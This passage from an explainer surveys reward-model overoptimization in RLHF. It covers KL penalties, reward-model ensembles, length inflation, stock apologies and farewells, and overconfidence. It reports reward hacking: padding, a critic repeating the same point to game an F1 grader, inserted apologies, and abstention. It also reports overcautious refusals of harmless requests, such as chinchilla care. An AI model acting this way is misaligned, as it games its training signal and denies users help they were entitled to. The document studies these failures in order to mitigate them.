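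The exact shape is less certain than these figures suggest. A curve in log M accounted for 99.0% in the same test, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square-root form fitted better by a statistically significant margin. Across all proxies, the square-root form's fit was 97% to 99% with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Under either form, the returns from more data are very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4.

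The law describes a ceiling on quality but does not explain the fall. The theory assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of its comparisons. Such a proxy rates unfamiliar responses as average, so quality would level off under more optimization. A trained network may instead give an unfamiliar response a high score, an error the theory does not cover. The experiments also used no human labels, and they simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting samples from the starting policy instead of training a policy, so they could not find text that the starting policy almost never writes.

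### The KL penalty

The most common way to slow the fall is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty weights and found that each one made training settle at a smaller divergence from the starting model. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same as in a run without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between score and quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

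If the penalty only decides where training stops, its usefulness depends on choosing the right stopping point, which the proxy score does not indicate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found that with a single reward model they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and that this weight also gave up a significant part of the improvement. The ellipses in the translation experiment spread despite a weight of 0.1 (on a different score scale), probably because a common punctuation mark adds so little divergence.

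A KL penalty can fail more fundamentally when reward-model errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a large error declines more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence from the reference model, while their true quality is no better than the reference model's. Such a policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but very occasionally produces a response with an enormous score.

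Suppose the reference model's probability of scoring above t is 1/t³. If a new policy moves 1% of its responses to scores above 1,000, the average score rises by at least 10 points and the policy's divergence from the reference model is about 0.15 nats. Moving one response in 100,000 to scores above a million raises the average as much, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the scores were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, moving 1% of responses to scores above 1,000 would produce a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

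The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Limiting scores to a fixed range rules them out. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary samples were close to a normal distribution, though it was unclear whether the 7-billion-parameter model's scores for random tokens had heavy tails. They also searched for token sequences that this model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

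Light-tailed errors bring a different puzzle. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and also independent of quality, weakening the penalty eventually raises quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper bound. The tilting formula shows why the error does no harm. Write the score as V + X, quality plus error, and let β again be the penalty weight. The optimum multiplies each response's original probability by e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The optimal policy then has the same distribution of quality as if the reward model made no errors at all. (With heavy tails that average is infinite, so no optimum exists.)

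Gao and colleagues did observe a fall in quality, so one of the conditions must have failed in their experiment. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depended on quality, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Such dependence can do damage even when the reward model is right on average. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on middling responses, and those errors average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, and stronger selection never reaches the best responses. The three-response example from Gans in the previous section has the same structure, since the response with the lowest quality had the largest error in its favour. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves toward such overscored responses but doesn't correct their scores.

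### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a response that scores too high on one may not score too high on the others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and in some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

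With best-of-n, taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models or penalizing disagreement among them prevented any fall in quality up to n = 12,500, the largest value tested. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, because one model that greatly overrates a response can pull the average up. Under reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced the fall but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single model had needed, eliminated the fall without noticeably reducing quality.

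*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that human comparisons left much of its reward models' behaviour undetermined. The team pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch and trained five reward models from each, giving 25 for every task and model size. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Agreement fell further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

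Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may have inflated all three figures. A separate language model not trained on those comparisons detected more overoptimization in the reinforcement learning runs.

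Eisenstein and colleagues then described five artifacts that ensembles failed to prevent. In the comparison data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. In an assistant trained for helpfulness, that share rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

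Their explanation is that ensemble members disagree most about borderline cases close to the training data. Far from the data, they may all extrapolate in the same direction, in which case disagreement can't be used to detect errors. The list result came from averaging the five scores. Two members did not follow the pattern, so a more cautious rule might have reduced the effect. In the paper's experiments, however, taking the lowest score generally worked less well than the alternatives.

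The two papers also count different things as errors. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the same network provided the labels and judged the final outputs, so any bias in the labels counted as quality. An ensemble can average out errors that arise by chance in training, but it can't detect a bias that all its members learned from the same labels.

A KL penalty also barely restrains the list habit. The starting policy had learned from the preferred answers, so it probably already wrote lists about 8% of the time. Raising that share to 50% needs a divergence of only about 0.6 nats. Lists are therefore an amplified pattern, at least relative to the text the model started from.

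Training five language models from scratch is expensive, so later work has mostly looked for cheaper designs. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models built from several specialized parts, lists ensembles that share one network and differ only in their output layers, ensembles that differ in small added modules, and single models made by averaging the parameters of several. All of these save money by sharing more of the network, but such sharing made the members' mistakes alike in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues.

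### Fresh comparisons and adversarial training

Another remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Developers pause training at intervals, collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses, and retrain the reward model on them. If the policy has begun to fill its answers with the word "conduct", labelers now see those answers and can reject them. This directly addresses missing coverage, because the new comparisons include kinds of text that the earlier training data lacked.

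Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula without running the experiment. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), with β as the fitted coefficient. The total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The rounds therefore add βd log k to the gold score. This improvement comes entirely from the β term, which is associated with the extremal effect. Ordinary noise still lowers the score by reducing α. The formula also implies that ten rounds could reach ten times the peak gain of a single round. The gain cannot keep growing indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the law to break down when the rounds become too short.

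Pang and colleagues consider repeated annotation effective but expensive, especially for tasks such as translation that need bilingual experts. It also can't correct the labelers' own biases. If they prefer confident answers to accurate ones, each new round of comparisons will contain the same preference.

Adversarial training, the subject of *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), generally uses an automated search to find responses that the reward model overrates, before the policy finds them. Developers then add these responses to the reward model's training data as examples of bad text. They can include strange text that no labeler would think to write and that an ordinary policy would produce only after long training.

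The method depends on the search. Kwa and colleagues' search took eight hours on a single processor, covered a tiny part of more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, and could not rule out much higher scores elsewhere. The method also requires a way to identify high-scoring responses that are bad, which is easy for a string of random tokens but hard for an answer that is slightly too flattering. Removing one artifact may also lead to another. Pang and colleagues suspect that a policy prevented from using one favoured token would switch to others, or to features that are harder for people to notice.

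## Length inflation

Language models usually write longer answers after training against a reward model. If labelers choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter one, the reward model can learn to use length to predict their choices. The policy then earns a higher score by writing more. Eventually it may write answers longer than any the labelers compared, at which point extra length no longer indicates quality.

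### From a slight preference to a strong cue

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed this process in three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD contains assistant replies that a language model wrote under different instructions. For example, the instructions for the reply meant to lose might include a request to be unhelpful. A rule that always picks the longer answer would match 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

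The reward models learned to favor longer answers. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and found that the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of the labels in its test data, and always picking the longer answer would give roughly half of the model's advantage over random guessing.

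Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the two scores in each training pair to find out why the cue becomes so strong. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the reward model barely learned to tell those answers apart. When the difference was large, the model had usually given the longer answer the higher score, whether that answer was labeled better or worse. They suggest that a small set of easy pairs has an outsized influence on what the reward model learns.

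Reinforcement learning then moved the policy toward long answers. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, compared with an average of 169 in the comparisons. On RLCD, it grew from 59 to 94, compared with 45 in the data. The extremal effect described in the previous section would apply to answers longer than any in the comparisons, but these averages don't show how many there were.

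A policy can also write more without moving far from the reference model. Suppose the reference model has a 1 in 100 chance of ending its answer at each token, so its answers average 100 tokens. Lowering that chance to 1 in 230 raises the average to 230 tokens and adds only about 0.47 nats of divergence. Real answers do not end at random, so the actual figure is probably higher. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the weight of the KL penalty, the average length on WebGPT fell from 230 to 120 tokens. On Stack it fell only from 257 to 250, and on RLCD it rose from 94 to 97.

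In an earlier test that didn't involve training a policy, Stiennon and colleagues found that the reward model itself favored longer summaries. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edits also shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

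The human judges also chose shortening edits less often than edits in general, by about 8 percentage points. Either they had some preference for length or those edits were smaller improvements. The reward model's preference for shortening edits fell by about 20 points, well beyond any bias in these human judgments.

### How much of the gain was length

The average score can rise solely because answers get longer. Suppose answers of about 100 tokens score 0 and answers of about 200 tokens score 1, both before and after training. If the model gave only short answers before training and gives only long ones afterward, its average score rises by 1, although answers of any given length score no higher than before.

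Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in score after training was not explained by length. They sorted answers into 20-token length bands, compared scores before and after training within each band, and averaged the gains, weighting each band by its number of answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
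| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for much less of the gain on Stack, probably because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length. The WebGPT and Stack estimates depend on the few length bands that contained answers from both before and after training. Runs with the stronger KL penalty had more overlap, and length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. In those runs, the share not due to length was 15.1% on WebGPT, 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack.

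The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a formula that measures only length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, with L set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. OpenAI models simulated human annotators to evaluate answers to 500 prompts from each dataset. In these evaluations, a policy trained only to reach a target length improved about as much as one trained on human or synthetic preferences.

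The simulated judges may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons with ordinary samples. The policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so a penalized policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD, but hardly changed on Stack.

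### When readers want the longer answer

This result supports an objection to calling length an artifact. A longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs, and Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate goal. In the summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers rated the models trained on feedback higher for accuracy, coherence and especially coverage. Coverage is how much of the post's important information the summary includes, and improving it usually takes more words.

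Stiennon and colleagues had also limited the human-written summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens to reduce the influence of length, but their policies still learned to write longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the advantage of feedback training over supervised fine-tuning. After an adjustment for length, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, a drop of about 5 percentage points.

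Longer answers therefore count as an artifact only to the extent that the reward model scores the extra length higher than readers would. The shortening edits can show this because in them labelers tried to improve the summary while removing words, but the average length of a policy's output cannot. People also pad their writing, so ordinary long answers are at most an exaggeration of a human habit.

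### Direct training on comparisons

Length inflation doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the earlier expression for the score, β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, and puts it into the pairwise loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*. Since both responses answer the same prompt, log Z cancels:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)))

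Here y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one. Developers use this loss to train the policy on the comparisons, and β log(π/π₀) serves as an implicit reward. If longer responses are preferred more often in the data, training can lower the loss by making long responses more probable.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on the Reddit summaries, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. As the policy diverged further from the reference model, quality rose and then fell, much as it does with a separate reward model. With a weak KL constraint, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data.

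They then measured the share of variation in the implicit reward that length alone could explain. This share was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and it was higher for every model when a strong constraint kept the policy close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a policy relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or can't move far from the reference model. The effect of the constraint also fits the calculation above, in which a policy can become much wordier while diverging from the reference model by half a nat.

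Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the DPO objective and tested it on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty improved the length-adjusted win rate, but quality still peaked and then fell, possibly more sharply than before. At small divergences, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. Some other feature must therefore have contributed to the fall.

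### Repetition as padding

A policy can also add length by repeating itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports this behavior in critics, which are language models trained to compare two responses in writing and then choose the better one. Because a critic could choose correctly for bad reasons, training included both an outcome reward for the right choice and a process reward for making the same points as a human critique.

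They first scored a critique by recall, the share of the human's points that it mentioned. The critics learned to make too many points, which raised the reward but lowered their performance on benchmarks. The team then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's own points that match the human's. This worked at first, but late in long training runs the critics began to repeat identical critiques. Their responses became extremely long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

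An invented example shows how repetition could increase a critic's reward. A human critique makes two points, and the critic makes one that matches and one that does not. Recall and precision are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5. The process reward required an F1 above 0.5, so the critic gets no reward. If the critic states the matching point nine times and the grader counts each copy, precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to about 0.64, enough to get the reward.

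The team responded by instructing the grader, another language model, to check for repeated arguments first. They report the behaviour as a practical observation and do not measure how often it occurred. The repetition looks less like ordinary human padding than the longer WebGPT answers do, since a human reviewer has little reason to give the same criticism nine times in the same words.

### A rival cause in the training algorithm

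Answers can also grow longer without any error in the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) traced one such increase to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also divides each response's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the response.

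This division weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token in the short answer receives a weight of −0.01 and each token in the long one receives −0.001. Training therefore discourages the short mistake more strongly, and over many updates the policy's wrong answers become longer. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones.

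Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a fixed checker for the final answer. They compared GRPO with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. Answers grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising quickly, so the bias does not explain all of the growth. Under GRPO, answers kept growing after the rise in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on test problems much shorter.

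The size of the effect depends on the setting. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect responses gave longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, which supports the explanation. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little influence in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers largely balance each other within a single step. It describes a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that uses the likelihood of whole responses, where low accuracy lengthens answers and high accuracy shortens them.

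Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including the one in TRL, the software library that Singhal and colleagues used. The software may therefore have caused part of the length increase that Singhal and colleagues measured. But when they balanced the Stack comparisons by removing pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the trained policy wrote only 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203. The only intended change was in the reward model's data, which suggests that the reward model was the main cause. Division by length also can't explain the results of the edit test by Stiennon and colleagues, which involved no policy training, or the length increase under DPO, whose loss doesn't divide by length.

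### Corrections and their side effects

Training on the balanced Stack data also produced better answers, which the simulated judges preferred to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. Balancing worked poorly on the other datasets. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so having equal numbers of long and short winners did not stop the reward model from relying on length.

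Singhal and colleagues also tried subtracting a length penalty from the score. On WebGPT and Stack, training then failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, the average answer shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, but the answers won only 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary training.

A length penalty that shortens answers can also have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

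They interpret this as optimization moving from length to confidence, another feature that the reward model overrates. The penalty may also have reduced hedging directly, because a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" adds tokens and so increases the penalty.

A test on a fixed set of responses can show that a corrected score no longer depends on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature or lowers true quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set. The difference appears only in the new responses a policy produces when it is optimized against the corrected score. None of the 30 published papers on corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported the evidence needed to show that a correction had succeeded.

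Developers can also correct for length in evaluation rather than in training. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often judges would prefer a model's answers if the competing answers were equally long. This prevents a model from winning through wordiness alone, but it can also remove credit for useful detail. It does not stop the reward model from rewarding length during training.

Not all recent reward models favour long answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still lists a preference for long responses among common faults, but it cites 2023 results from Singhal and colleagues. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct answer and a wordy correct one. The incorrect answers averaged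 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the wordy ones 477.

An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect. A policy trained against such a model could learn to be too brief, as the summarizer that wrote two-token summaries did. Human writing contains both long and short answers, so the direction of the artifact depends on the reward model's errors.

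Fein and colleagues propose a correction inside the reward model. They average its activations separately over wordy and concise correct answers, treat the difference between the averages as a direction that represents wordiness, and remove the component along that direction before the model computes a score. This narrowed the gap in both kinds of reward model without lowering accuracy on concise answers, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models. But by the argument in *Reward Bias Substitution*, accuracy on a fixed benchmark cannot show which feature a policy will exploit once length no longer raises the score.

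## Stock hedges, apologies, refusals and farewells

A short phrase can raise a response's score, just as extra length can, and the policy can attach the same phrase to almost any response. As a result, stock apologies, disclaimers and goodbyes appear whether or not they fit the conversation.

### How a phrase becomes a formula

Suppose some of the comparisons concern customer complaints, and in two thirds of these, a reply with an apology beats an otherwise equal reply without one. The pairwise loss is lowest when the apology adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the score, because σ(0.69) is about two thirds. Any phrase that is more common in well-rated responses can raise the score in the same way.

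A reward model receives the prompt along with the response, so it could learn that apologies help only after a complaint. To learn this, it needs comparisons in which labelers reject a response because of a needless apology. If the starting model rarely apologizes to someone asking about train times, labelers rarely see such a response, and a reward model that ignores the context has almost the same loss as one that uses it.

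The policy can then collect the bonus easily, because an apology is a few familiar tokens that add only a few nats of KL divergence, whereas improving an answer means changing many tokens in ways that depend on the question. If only one of eight equally good answers to a prompt includes an apology, that answer scores highest and training reinforces it.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this, and the run collapsed. The paper presents the run as a single illustration and does not report how often the policy apologized, so the example shows that this failure occurs but not how common it is.

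Their remedy is a reward model that also reads the policy's internal activations and keeps learning during the run. For each prompt, the update treats the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. This requires no new human judgments, but a reward model that overrates apologies would keep choosing apologetic winners. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in one run and 78.6% in another, but these averages can't show whether the method would remove a bias toward apologies.

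### Comfort and refusal

In Anthropic's 2022 paper *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained a chatbot to be harmless, with a language model judging its answers against a list of written principles. Overtrained versions were sometimes too harsh, or added boilerplate to most of their answers to hostile test prompts. One line told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". People write this to someone in distress, so it is misplaced in a reply to a request for help with a crime.

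The team rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction. They also limited the judge's probabilities, which served as labels, to between 0.4 and 0.6, because when the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it nearly always gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. With a label of 0.99, the pairwise loss is lowest when the preferred response scores log 99, or 4.6 points, higher than the other, but with a label of 0.6 the best difference is only log 1.5, or 0.41 points. With the softer label, a phrase that distinguishes the two responses can therefore add much less to a response's score.

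*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a policy that refused harmless requests after training against a standard reward model. One user wanted information about keeping a chinchilla, another asked whether imported Japanese and Korean cars were more valuable than other imports, and a third wanted to put out food for wild deer. Each time, the policy apologized, refused and cited its ethical principles. It then offered mental-health advice and repeated, with small variations, that the user could "reach out for help and support". A policy trained with a KL penalty answered all three questions normally.

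The reward model was trained on two Anthropic datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and each supplied about half the prompts for reinforcement learning. A refusal is often the better response when the request is harmful. The reward model probably learned to score the wording of a refusal highly whether or not the request was harmful. Miao and colleagues did find more exploitation on the harmlessness prompts than on the helpfulness ones.

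Reinforcement learning introduced the refusal, but the supervised model it started from already tended to repeat itself. That model's answer about chinchillas was informative, but it gave its whole text twice, word for word.

To detect such responses, Miao and colleagues use InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a list of numbers and computes the score from that list. Its training objective favours lists that predict people's preferences and penalizes any other information they carry about the text. The researchers then collect responses from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and calculate the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new response, with list s, lies from this group:

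D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

For a list of one number, D is the number of standard deviations between the response and the average. With two uncorrelated numbers, a response 3 standard deviations from the average on one and 4 on the other has a D of 5. If the lists are normally distributed, only about 4 in a million of the starting model's responses would be at least that far from the average. InfoRM flags a response when the probability of a distance that large is below 1%, and the share of flagged responses indicates how much the policy is exploiting the reward model. Developers can stop training when the share jumps.

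Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 check responses for excessive caution, off-target answers, and wordy or repetitive text. The responses it flagged lay much farther from the starting model's responses than the others. With a standard reward model, the flagged share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4's labels combine all these faults, so the results don't include a separate rate for overcautious replies.

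The method measures distance from the starting model, not quality, so it can catch only some stock phrases. A refusal to discuss chinchillas stands out because the starting model would answer the question, but a needless disclaimer that the starting model already adds to a third of its answers would not look unusual, even if the trained model added it to every answer.

Training with InfoRM as the reward model also improved the policy, but adding a KL penalty to training with a standard reward model gave much of the same benefit on harmlessness prompts. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy in 63.6% of comparisons and the standard policy in 7.6%, with the rest tied. When the standard policy was trained with a KL penalty, the figures were 34.9% and 28.4%.

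Released chatbots have refused harmless requests too. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives 2023 examples of users asking how to "kill" a process, meaning to stop a running program, and models declining to help harm it. He warns against blaming the training method alone, because the developers' data guidelines determine how cautious a model should be, and a deployed model's standing instructions also affect its refusals. He says such refusals have become less prominent. A released chatbot's refusal is therefore weak evidence of overoptimization unless someone also knows how the model behaved before training or how the reward model scored the reply.

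### Goodbyes in mid-conversation

The best-measured formula comes from Meta's chatbot. Users could mark a message they liked with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of ordinary messages received one, so they raised the share to 10% in the training data.

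The developers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used the same learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but each gave the predicted heart a different weight. They tested each version on real users with at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
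| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation on good terms. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. But the farewell may not have caused the heart, because a user who is happy and about to leave is likely both to receive a goodbye and to react warmly. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law mentioned earlier, since saying goodbye to all users does not make them happy and ready to leave.

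The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. When a user typed gibberish several times, it answered "Bye!" and wished them well turn after turn. Han and colleagues found this repetition most often after unclear prompts, and did not see it in the moderate version. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which may reflect a general tendency to close the conversation. The farewells were not padding, since message length barely changed.

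These farewells are misplaced patterns, and they are rare. Even the aggressive version used "bye" in fewer than 3% of messages. The increase over the baseline requires less than 0.02 nats of divergence on its own, so a KL penalty would do little to prevent it.

In a test on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts, the heart predictor's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts from real users. It also correctly predicted that the new versions would receive more hearts. The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

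The predicted hearts and the actual hearts rose together, unlike in the usual account of overoptimization. The problem was that hearts are an incomplete measure of a good conversation. A more accurate heart predictor might reward farewells less, but it would still not measure whether an answer was useful. The drop in helpfulness is some evidence of harm, although that score also came from a learned reward model.

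The results also don't show how many of the extra hearts came from farewells. The main change Han and colleagues noticed was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. They suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, but did not test this. A helpfulness model should give a goodbye a lower score unless the user is leaving.

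### Missing answers under a hand-written reward

A policy might also learn that avoiding an answer is safer than giving one. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, report what looks like an extreme case in legal reasoning, although the reward in their experiment was a hand-written formula and not a learned model:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × words

The formula measures each feature in standard deviations from the starting model's average, up to a limit of 3. It gives no extra reward for correct answers. Sahoo and Shenk used the formula to train an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks, and tested the model on 320 new questions.

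After training, the model gave an answer in the required form 10.9% of the time, down from 90.0%. Overall accuracy fell from 50.0%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%, because a missing answer counted as wrong. The average response grew from 107 to 193 words.

Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward. But the proof assumes that a response can have the same length, citations and legal terms with or without a final answer, so adding "Answer: Yes" to a long response does not change its reward. The proof therefore shows that short answers score lower than long responses, but not that a policy earns more reward by withholding an answer.

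The length limit offers a simpler explanation. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and averaged 250 during the second half of training. Because the prompt asked for the answer at the end, many responses were probably cut off before reaching it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this effect from a learned habit of not answering, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would help. They ran the training only once.

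If the model were abstaining when it was likely to be wrong, it should have been more accurate on the questions it did answer. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the second figure is based on about 35 answers, with a confidence interval from 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five. There is no good evidence that the model had learned to recognize when its answers were likely to be wrong. The case also can't show that reward models overrate abstention, because it didn't involve a learned reward model.

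### When expressed doubt lowers the score

Several studies find that training pushes models away from caution. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that publicly deployed language models seldom signalled uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When prompted to state their confidence, the models were overconfident, and on average 47% of their confident answers were incorrect. Zhou and colleagues also studied comparison data used in training and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

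In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues found a similar bias in reward models. When responses explicitly stated a confidence level, reward models tended to score high confidence above low confidence regardless of the response's quality, and reinforcement learning made the policy overstate its confidence. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty that made a policy more confident, which fits this pattern.

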